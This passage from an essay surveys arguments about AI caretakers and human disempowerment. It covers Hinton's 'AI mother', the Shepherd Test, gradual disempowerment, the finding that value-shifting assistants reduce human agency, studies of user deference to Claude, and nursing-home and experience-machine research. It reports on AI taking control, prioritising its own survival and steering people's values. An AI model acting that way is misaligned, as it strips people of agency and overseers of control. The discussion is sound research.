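Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his talk that motherhood was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity. Hinton could reply that people won't have that choice, because if an AI is far more intelligent than everyone else, humans can't keep control by insisting on it.

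Much of the disagreement between Hinton and Li is about what AI will become. When they shared a stage at Ai4 a year later, Li said that AI "is a tool" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). If she is right, AI doesn't need to be a mother. But her objection doesn't depend entirely on that forecast. Someone who agreed with Hinton about superintelligence could still say that adults who live as babies have lost something important, and that this is a reason not to build it. Hinton may agree, since he has supported a ban.

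Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, described the proposal as a simplified version of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his reply. He would build AI that can act only to complete objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. The two most important would be submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over. LeCun compares the guardrails to the drives evolution built into animals.

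LeCun and Hinton agree that developers should build concern for people into AI from the start. Unlike Hinton's AI mother, LeCun's AI would take orders, leaving humans in charge. That makes his design preferable for anyone who values agency, if it works. It needs a definition of "submission" that a superintelligence can't get around, and Hinton's argument starts from the belief that no such definition exists.

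### A mother whose children never grow up

Human parents usually expect to become unnecessary. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act for themselves rather than aiming at a fixed result. The writer Brian Christian adds that an AI could fail at this by spoiling people. Rousse thinks people would then lose their own capacity to care about things, which needs practice like any other skill. People get no practice if an AI settles every uncertainty and picks the best option each time.

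Hinton told Zhao that a mother whose disabled child will never be as clever as she is still wants that child to do as well as possible. The AI could likewise encourage people to learn and make decisions, even though they would never catch up with it. This addresses the worry that an AI's care would spoil people, but not the worry about its power over them. A disabled adult has legal rights against a parent, and courts and neighbours can step in if the parent treats them badly. Hinton mentioned that social pressure, as well as instinct, makes mothers look after babies, but only other AIs could put such pressure on an AI mother.

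The phrase "rather limited potential" also depends on humans staying as they are. An AI mother that wanted humans to grow up might help them become more intelligent, as Yudkowsky wished for the people of the Culture. It might also overrule them for their own good, which raises a problem of consent that doesn't arise in Hinton's comparison, because nobody expects a mother to get her baby's consent.

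### How would ants align humans?

Even a devoted caretaker needs some idea of what the creatures in its care want. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, doubts that humans could give a superintelligence that idea. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants had been able to make humans serve their interests, and writes seven short memoirs by such humans. He assumes that the humans obey perfectly and asks whether the ants would be well off.

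In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, because ants understand bridges and anteaters. The humans never develop medicine, so they stand by when disease destroys the colonies. In another, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the ants. Conitzer points out that the ants could neither have foreseen this nor understood it afterwards.

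Tighter limits prevent the farms but also much of the help. Humans who may only give information can tell ants where food is, but can't explain a fungus. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from its nest, but can't use an antifungal. Balogh's water world has a small version of the same problem, in which a table of judgements made for one request at a time rates delay favourably when two people are thirsty, and one of them then goes without water.

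The sixth memoir comes closest to a caretaker outcome. Humans have spread across the galaxy to protect the ants from meteorites, volcanoes and the ageing of the Sun. The anthill is sacred, so nobody may alter it, and the ants stay on Earth without knowing that other planets exist. Conitzer allows that some people would find this acceptable, but he wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread beyond Earth, even if that meant slightly different anthills. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, but it can't ask them, and ants with that understanding would hardly be ants any more.

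One objection is that people, unlike ants, can talk, as Grace pointed out about trade. Conitzer considers a future in which AI is only somewhat more intelligent than people, who could still contribute to decisions if given enough explanation. He doubts that AI would stop there, and suspects that some things are permanently beyond human understanding. A caretaker would still have an easier job than the one he describes, because it could keep people fed, healthy and free from pain without their input on subjects like physics. The difficulty returns when the AI has to decide what else would be good for them, a decision that the motherly AI in Hinton's proposal would make itself.

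### A test of how AI treats the weak

How an AI treats weaker agents might be evidence of how it would later treat humans. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose a "Shepherd Test" based on this idea in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*. In their example, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The main robot is rewarded only for how well the household runs. Researchers would watch whether it helps, controls or sacrifices the others, and would ask it to justify what it did.

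The test scores four things from 0 to 1, namely how far the AI uses weaker agents for its own goals ($I$), how far it controls them ($C$), how much it cares for them without benefit to itself ($K$), and how highly it ranks its own survival ($P$). To pass, it must reach a threshold $\tau$ on each:

$$I \ge \tau_I,\quad C \ge \tau_C,\quad K \ge \tau_K,\quad P \ge \tau_P$$

The thresholds for use, control and self-preservation are all well above 0.5, while the threshold for care is somewhere in the middle range. A shepherd both protects and culls the flock, and an AI scores better on the test if it can do both and explain why.

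Hinton's AI mother would fail the test because she would use people too little and place too little value on her own survival. Bouneffouf and colleagues present the test mainly as a way to recognise a dangerous level of intelligence, so a pass isn't meant to be reassuring. But they also write that an AI that passed would see the ethical risks of "domesticating" humans and avoid them, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that an AI must exert strong control to pass. A test for caretakers would need nearly the opposite thresholds, requiring high care and little use of the weak, and it would have to work even if the AI recognised it as a test.

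Bouneffouf and colleagues describe possible simulations but report no experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the full test since. Balogh's experiments cover one part of it by measuring whether a network helps people when its own task earns more reward. They don't show how a capable AI would treat weaker beings if nobody had installed a veto.

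## Losing control step by step to helpful AI

Hinton's AI mother would be in charge because she was more capable than anyone else. People could also end up in the care of AI without any single AI taking charge. Businesses, governments and families might each keep giving jobs to machines that do them better, until people had little influence over anything important.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this might happen. No AI in its account has to deceive anyone or seek power, and each can do exactly what its owner asks, so this would not be an AI takeover.

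### Institutions that stop needing people

Economies, cultures and states serve people, though imperfectly, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that none of these systems can run without human work and thought. For example, a government that lets its farmers starve will soon run short of food. People easily overlook this dependence because no society has ever existed without it.

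In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complicated ones. AI could do the complicated ones too. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would then lose business to competitors that didn't.

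People would also stop preparing for work they expected AI to take. If students think accountancy will soon be automatic, fewer will spend years learning it, which gives firms another reason to automate it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Workers would therefore be able to infer little about their future from good wages in the meantime.

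The argument about culture starts from the premise that ideas compete to spread. Until now they have spread through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs wrote, passed on and consumed most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely without doing people any good. One early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

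Sydney did little real harm. Culture is the hardest of the three cases to assess because it also shapes what people want. But human culture could lose influence without declining. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little power over the states they live in.

### A state that lives on AI profits

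Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and cooperate day to day so that laws work. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government gets most of its income from sources other than taxes, usually oil. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect.

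This could happen even as people became richer. Suppose a country's citizens live on wages, which are 60% of output, and the government taxes all income at 30%. AI then makes the economy five times larger but reduces wages to 5% of output, and the government uses some of its new revenue to pay everyone a basic income.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 500 |
| Wages | 60 | 25 |
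| Tax from wages | 18 | 7.5 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 142.5 |
| Basic income | 0 | 60 |
| What citizens have to spend | 42 | 77.5 |

Citizens now have 85% more to spend, but a general strike would stop only 5% of the government's revenue. Before AI, it would have stopped at least 60%, and probably nearly all of it, since the factories would have closed too. The government could now take away more than three-quarters of its citizens' income by cancelling one payment.

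Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear, especially if AI had also replaced the soldiers and police who might have refused to fire on a crowd.

Norway is a counterexample, because it has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, army and ministries. The AI-funded state would not need its citizens for that work either, and no country has tested whether democracy survives then.

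### Why the remedies could backfire

Using one of the three systems to protect people from another, as when a government regulates companies, can give the protecting system more power over them. A basic income solves an economic problem by making citizens depend on the state, just as the state is becoming less dependent on them. If the government also regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they heard about the government.

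Influence can spread in harmful directions too. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes, and AI companies could spend far more on resisting limits to automation. A country that accepted those limits might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human control.

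### Would the comfort last?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of everything, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The citizens in the example are at the relative stage, since their spending has risen from 42 to 77.5 while its share of output has fallen from 42% to 15.5%. Their situation is roughly the caretaker outcome, except that no one has decided to be the caretaker.

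They doubt that it would last because people and AIs both need land, energy and raw materials. If AI businesses can earn more by covering a field with solar panels than a farmer can by growing wheat on it, they will outbid the farmer. Food could become unaffordable while entertainment and medical advice were almost free. Suppliers might also stop maintaining things that only humans use. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

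This seems to contradict Christiano's estimate that an AI could spare humanity for a tiny fraction of its resources, but he was counting resources across billions of galaxies. The competition here would happen on Earth, where people occupy much of the useful land. More importantly, as Greenblatt conceded, competition could override a slight wish for people to live. Thousands of rival AI firms might each have that wish and still buy the field.

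The post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls it unlikely that humans would survive for long after losing control. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate is a 50% chance that humanity will cede control gradually in a way that ends in extinction, with the last deaths most probably between 2040 and 2050. The step from lost influence to starvation is the least certain part of the argument, because feeding everyone would take an ever smaller share of a fast-growing economy, and a government with even modest goodwill could pay for it.

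### What critics say

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a real weakness, because mass unemployment could lead to riots, bank failures or a change of government, any of which might halt the building of data centres. The process might then stop halfway, or end in a sudden crisis instead of a comfortable decline. The objection is weaker against the invented country, where people have more money every year and little reason to riot.

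Other critics accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everybody would. They think the likelier result may be that a small group of humans, such as those who own the AI firms or command the army, keeps power and has everyone else in its care. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners might be unable to supervise AI work because of its speed and scale. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of what mattered at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owners can be displaced, but since the aristocrats lost to other humans, it doesn't show that machines would do the same.

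A third objection is that good AI would solve the problem itself. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to help people correct it, would prevent a gradual loss of control. People could ask a well-designed AI whether it was happening, and the AI would tell them. I think this would help a good deal with losses that people don't notice, but less when they notice and can't agree to stop. Most AIs will also work for companies and governments, and an AI that lets its owner correct it may serve an owner who no longer needs anyone else.

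### When an AI does what people intend

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) removes the conflict of interest by imagining an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over decisions for someone who can't make them well. If the AI always chooses better, anyone who decides for themselves gets a worse result. People therefore make fewer decisions, lose the skill, and need the AI more.

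Krook holds that nothing could compensate for this loss of autonomy. He compares contented humans under an AI to the "happy slaves" whom American slaveholders cited to defend slavery, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were unhappiest. Douglass's point is a strong reason to distrust an owner's report that everyone is content. It doesn't establish that people without freedom can never be truly happy, as Krook also claims. Psychological experiments on control could partly test that claim.

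*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) explains how one person could lose control to a helpful AI. Many safety researchers aim for *intent-aligned* AI, which does what people intend. This aim treats human intentions as fixed. But an AI that gives advice also changes what people intend, so it can succeed either by meeting their wishes or by shifting them towards wishes that are easier to meet.

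An assistant that plans your evenings might learn that you usually accept Italian restaurants and suggest more of them, until after a year you ask for nothing else. It has granted every request you made, but you are now easier to satisfy because you consider fewer options. Mitelut and colleagues argue that optimisation pushes AI systems to narrow people's choices in this way, even if the systems never seek power. People might not notice, because the feeling of being in control is an unreliable guide to what caused an action.

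In simulations testing this idea, AI agents recommended actions to simulated humans. The agents learned from the results using temporal-difference learning, a standard method that keeps adjusting a program's estimate of how good each choice will turn out to be. They were truthful, followed the humans' intentions and never forced anyone to do anything. Even so, small biases that arose by chance could grow and change what the humans chose. When the agents could also influence human values, they changed people's goals drastically, even though their influence was between ten and a hundred times weaker than the other influences on those values.

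A simplified calculation, separate from their model, shows how such a weak influence could win. Suppose everyday influences push a person's values in random directions by an amount $\sigma$ at each step, while an AI pushes by a much smaller amount $\varepsilon$ but always the same way. After $n$ steps, the random pushes have mostly cancelled out and leave a typical shift of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, while the AI's pushes add up to $\varepsilon n$. The AI's effect becomes the larger one when

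$$\varepsilon n > \sigma\sqrt{n}, \quad \text{that is, when } n > \left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

If the AI's influence is a hundred times weaker, this takes 10,000 steps, or about a year and a half for someone who consults it twenty times a day.

The calculation fails if the other influences are steady too. Parents, friends and religious communities often pull people back towards the same values year after year, so a weak push from AI advice moves them only slightly. How much the advice changes people therefore depends on how strong those other ties are, and a simulation can't measure that.

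Mitelut and colleagues suggest a hard limit on how far an AI may influence values. They also want developers to treat preserving agency as a separate goal, so that an AI can't trade it away for usefulness. This resembles the veto in Balogh's water experiment. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses advice whose influence depends on the interaction itself. With such advice, a limit that is safe when someone first uses an AI might be too loose once they rely on it.

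They think AIs will increasingly have to judge what preserves human agency, because people can't foresee the long-term effects of their choices well enough. This is awkward for their plan, because an AI that decides which options people need in order to stay free is already acting as a guardian.

### What people ask Claude to decide

The largest study of this in real use comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models screened and rated the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

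The researchers count a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to oppose a building project in a forest, an AI might wrongly tell them the forest is scrubland, talk them into treating it as less important than they really think it is, or write a letter for them that misstates their view. The researchers usually couldn't tell what users really valued or what they did next, so they mostly rated a conversation's *potential* to cause these distortions.

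The loss of control can be as mild as asking Claude whether to send a message now. In severe cases, an AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might trust only the AI's moral judgement. Anthropic published approximate rates for such cases.

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
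| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over actions was the most common pattern at the mild and moderate levels, where people let Claude make a decision now and then, but the rarest at the severe level, where they let it run their lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

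Users usually deferred to Claude without being pushed. They asked what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to text someone, and often accepted the answer as given. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency. A few went much further, addressing Claude as "Master", calling themselves its servant or dog, and asking permission for everyday decisions. Severe deference of this general kind appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, and some of it was role-play.

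In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, for example by regretting a message to their partner that Claude had written. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Those ratings would not alert a developer to the problem, and neither would the reports from the simulated people in Balogh's experiment, which always came back as "fine".

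A company that trained an AI on such ratings might teach it to take over decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts and a *preference model*, a program that scores an AI's answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change how common disempowering replies were. The scores didn't encourage such replies as strongly as the raw ratings suggested, but they did little to discourage them.

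The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Tests of how AI treats a user's agency

What happens in a conversation depends on the user's requests as well as the AI's behaviour, so *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on the same 3,000 artificial requests, with 500 for each of six behaviours. Another AI deducted points from each answer for specified faults. Average scores were low to moderate on a 100-point scale.

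| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1 |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6 |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2 |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5 |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0 |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2 |

Scores don't rise steadily as models improve. The most recent models in the test, including GPT-5, scored between 62 and 81 on asking clarifying questions, while many older ones scored below 10. But Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 on maintaining social boundaries, for example by declining to be a user's romantic partner, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7. Developers can evidently build this behaviour into one model, then lose it or decide against it in a later one.

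Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. The test for that behaviour uses people with very odd priorities, such as someone who cares more about palindromes than money, and a model loses points for steering them back towards money, even though many people would want a friend to speak up. In a follow-up study, 468 people scored some of the answers and often disagreed with one another, so Sturgeon and colleagues have good reason to warn against using the scores to rank models.

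Newer models have similar weaknesses. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tests ten models in 48,540 conversations with a simulated user, who often presses for a definite answer. In the category for agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 43.9%. One model first gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, then, when pressed, told the user to turn it down. The tests are deliberately hard, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab also cautions that passing them does not show that users become more autonomous.

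### From conversations to a whole society

Two of the researchers on the Claude study, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study does not present its results as a test of that theory. It says people could lose influence over society with or without the individual disempowerment it measures.

Sharma and colleagues write that, under their definition, even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. By that standard, the humans in Tegmark's zoo could be fully empowered, since they know they are in a zoo and can sincerely lament it. Every conversation could therefore get a perfect score even if humanity had no say over its future.

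The data are relevant to one possible route to that future. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AIs will outcompete people working alone before AIs compete on their own. If members of those teams routinely let the AI choose, the economy could start to follow AI judgements while humans still held all the jobs. The study can't show whether this is happening, because it covers only one company's consumer product and looks at each conversation separately. It can't follow a person for a year, let alone a firm or a ministry.

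Kulveit and colleagues propose other things to measure, such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AIs make, and how complicated laws have become. In the invented country, the clearest warning would be in the government's accounts, where taxes on wages fell from 60% of revenue to 5%. Reading the citizens' conversations with their assistants wouldn't reveal the problem, since those conversations might all be excellent.

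## What experiments show about comfort without control

People may enjoy handing decisions to an AI, as many of Claude's users did, and still live badly after years of deciding very little. None of the evidence on whether they would tests life under a superintelligence. It all comes from humans, mostly from studies of people in nursing homes and surveys about an imaginary machine.

### An experiment in a nursing home

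The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing homes were making residents worse by leaving them almost nothing to decide. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they describe how they tested whether giving some decisions back would help.

The experiment took place in Hamden, Connecticut, in 1973. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers chose two floors of one home because their residents were similar, and randomly assigned each floor a treatment. The home's administrator then held a meeting on each floor. On the fourth floor, she stressed that residents were responsible for themselves. They were free to make choices, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. The staff made the decisions there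 and watered the residents' plants.

Langer and Rodin used questionnaires and observations of behaviour to compare the floors. Residents on the fourth floor improved significantly more in alertness, active participation and general wellbeing than those on the second. Average happiness on the fourth floor rose from 6.31 a week before the meetings to 6.65 three weeks after them, while on the second floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84.

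Those happiness scores cover only 45 people, about half the residents on the two floors. A bigger weakness is that the researchers randomised floors, not people, so each group had only one unit. If a well-liked nurse had started on the fourth floor that month, the results might have looked the same. The treatment also combined a speech, some choices and a plant, and nobody can tell which of them helped.

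### The deaths and the correction

The experiment owes much of its fame to a follow-up 18 months later. Nurses' ratings and health measures were still better on the fourth floor, where 7 of 47 residents (15%) had died, compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* recounts how the key finding became that people who watered their own plants lived longer.

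Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, reports that the journal later published a correction lowering the test statistic for the difference in deaths from 3.14 to 1.74. If the treatment had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for the original figure. Green also ran a more common test on the raw numbers, and the difference was again not statistically significant.

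The difference is still large, since the odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor. But if the death rates had been equal, the fourth floor would have had about ten deaths, so the effect amounts to roughly three people. Even the 8% is probably too favourable, because it treats the residents as independent cases when they shared a floor and its staff.

In the correction, Langer and Rodin called the result "only marginally significant" and asked for more caution. Few readers noticed. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference*, an article in a trade publication for care homes, cites the psychologist James Coyne's count of 848 citations for the plant study and six for the correction. Coyne wrote for Science-Based Medicine that any effect on deaths in such a small study was probably spurious. McKelvie (2014), another psychologist, answered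 Green that deaths were only a small part of the results and that the rest of the work still looked respectable. That seems fair, because the experiment gives some reason to think that responsibility made residents livelier and happier for a while, though very little to think it kept them alive.

### Later research on care homes

Replications of the experiment have been small. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes one in which 14 residents heard a message about control and responsibility and got real opportunities to exercise both, while another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. With groups that small, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

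There is also looser, correlational evidence from aged care. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, pooled 18 studies and found that residents' wellbeing had a correlation of 0.33 with autonomy and −0.16 with feeling controlled. The correlation with autonomy is fairly large for this kind of research, but variation in autonomy goes with only about 11% of the variation in wellbeing.

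These are correlations, and healthier residents can do more for themselves, so wellbeing probably increases autonomy to some extent. The measures also overlap. Bradshaw and colleagues count a resident's sense of competence and closeness to other people as part of the experience of autonomy, so a lonely person would score badly on both autonomy and wellbeing. They found only two randomised trials. The intervention reduced residents' anxiety in one and increased their physical activity in the other.

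Two other kinds of study support the same conclusion and have similar problems. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for 12 years and found that people who felt more in control were less likely to die. The paper adjusts for age and other factors and describes part of the link as causal, but an illness can take away a person's sense of control and then kill them. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, which still cites Langer and Rodin's work as a classic, describes homes that reorganised around residents' wishes, for example by letting them choose when to get up and have breakfast. Adverse health events fell after one such reform, but it changed the building and the routine at the same time.

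None of these studies is strong on its own, but together they make it likely that people in care benefit from some control over their daily lives. Nobody has measured the size of that benefit well.

### The experience machine

A caretaker might instead make people feel wonderful without giving them any choices. A 1974 thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick bears on whether this would be enough. He imagined an *experience machine* that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this as evidence against *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it.

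Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. When the philosopher Dan Weijers (2014) tested Nozick's original wording, 84% refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick’s experience machine* (2018) used a shorter version, and 71% refused.

Some of them had not accepted the terms of the question. About 34% of those who refused in Weijers's test resisted part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. He judged that another 10% had imagined something more frightening than Nozick described, and 9% disliked the idea of coming out every two years, as the 1974 version requires. If these groups don't overlap, discarding all their answers leaves 47% of the refusals. The share refusing is then

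$$\frac{0.84 \times 0.47}{0.84 \times 0.47 + 0.16} \approx 0.71$$

so misreadings can't account for the majority. (Philosophers, incidentally, misread the case at least as often as other people. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality did so, against 39% of the laypeople.)

### Attachment to the life one already has

People might also refuse to plug in because it means abandoning their present life. Psychologists call an irrational preference for things as they are *status quo bias*. To test for it, Felipe De Brigard (2010) told American undergraduates to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave. In one version their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another it was that of a millionaire in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered most to them, nearly everyone given the Monaco version should have chosen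 to leave.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that this only reverses the bias, because the machine is now the familiar life. Weijers had tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris must choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. But nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine, so Weijers's subjects were weighing reality against a much happier life. Rowland used the same story but made the two lives equally happy.

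| Version of the question | Study | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| You can enter Nozick's original machine | Weijers | 84% |
| You can enter the machine, shorter wording | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| You are already in it, and your real life is in prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| You are already in it, and in reality you are a millionaire | De Brigard | 50% |
| Boris has lived both ways, and the machine is far more enjoyable | Weijers | 45.5% |
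| Boris has lived both ways, and both are equally happy | Rowland | 90% |

The last two results look contradictory, but Rowland explains them together. Suppose a person gives some extra value $r$ to a life for being real, and expects happiness $h_R$ in reality and $h_M$ in the machine. They should choose reality when

$$h_R + r > h_M$$

When the two lives are equally happy, any positive $r$ is enough to make someone choose reality. When the machine is much more enjoyable, $r$ has to be large. Rowland's 90% therefore shows that nearly all of his 81 subjects gave reality some weight, but not that they gave it much. Weijers's result suggests that for about half of people, a big enough gain in happiness outweighs the value they place on reality. A hedonist could object that Rowland's survey had no box for "it makes no difference", but only one of the 73 subjects who chose reality said, when explaining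 their answer, that they would have ticked such a box.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. He adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences. His explanation fits the first four rows much better than the last, where neither life is more familiar to Boris and the machine can't fail.

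Even the attachment he found may not be irrational. Basil Smith argues that people who stay put may be trying to keep their existing relationships, which is a good reason to stay. Weijers examined this in a later survey, *Experience machine experiments*, and his evidence suggests that relationships matter a lot. Somebody who would leave Monaco for a machine that contained their children is showing love for their children more than a bias towards the familiar.

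All this makes it risky to judge a caretaker by asking people whether they would like one. People alive at the start might reject a good arrangement because they would be losing the life they know, and their grandchildren, having known nothing else, might defend a bad one. De Brigard's prison result also suggests that most people will accept an illusion when the alternative is miserable enough. Those who call the caretaker outcome "least bad" have that sort of choice in mind.

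### Daily control and collective control

The two bodies of work support fairly modest conclusions. Some control over daily life appears to matter to wellbeing, and many people want more from life than pleasant experience. That is enough to count against the crudest caretakers, such as one that sedates people or leaves them with nothing to do.

A defender of the caretaker outcome can accept both conclusions. A superintelligence could read the same studies and let people choose their homes, raise their children, run their towns and take on work that is hard for them. People would not need to live in a tank, and their friends would be real.

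One objection to this reply is that a staged challenge is a small experience machine. If the staff quietly replace every plant that a resident forgets to water, the resident only seems to be responsible for the plants. The same objection applies to the protector god, which protects people's feeling of control. To give people real responsibility, a caretaker would have to let some things go wrong, including some that it could easily prevent. It could do this without letting anyone starve, much as good parents do. The defender can fairly say that a capable caretaker could supply nearly everything these experiments measured.

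Humans would still lack control over their collective future, and neither kind of study measures that. The administrator in Connecticut was in charge of both floors throughout. She gave the fourth floor its responsibilities in a speech and could presumably have taken them back. The experiment gave neither floor a say in who ran the home. It compared two styles of caretaking, and the better one left residents more to do.

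The experience machine thought experiment deliberately leaves out collective control. In Nozick's 1989 version, "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machines, so nobody has to refuse in order to help others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against thinking of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines have conquered humanity, because people would then react to being enslaved as well as to the illusion. This precaution is right for a test of hedonism, but it means the thought experiment can't show how people feel about being ruled by machines.

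To measure the effect of collective control, researchers would need to compare communities that govern themselves with communities that don't but are equally comfortable and equally free from day to day. The effect on wellbeing might be small. Most people now have one vote among millions and seldom think about it, and many could probably lose it without becoming less cheerful. Someone who judges futures only by how people feel would find that reassuring. But most of Rowland's subjects thought Boris should choose the real life even though it would make him no happier, so they might not want to give up self-government even if people felt just as well without it.

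## Sparrow's objection: a kind owner is still an owner

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who took Minsky's remark as his starting point, argued in 2023 that people under a kind superintelligence would be unfree however content they felt. In his view, the problem with being a pet is the owner's power over it and has little to do with how the owner behaves. A dog can roam the house only because its owner lets it, and the owner can shut the door at any time.

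Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old tradition called *republicanism* (unrelated to any modern party).

### Freedom as the absence of a master

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) contrasts Pettit's theory with the better-known ideas of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin's *negative liberty* means being able to act without obstruction from other people. His *positive liberty* means being one's own master, for instance by keeping one's impulses under rational control. A slave whose kind master never interferes has negative liberty, because nobody obstructs him. Republicans think a theory that calls him free is badly wrong, because he does what he likes only with his master's permission.

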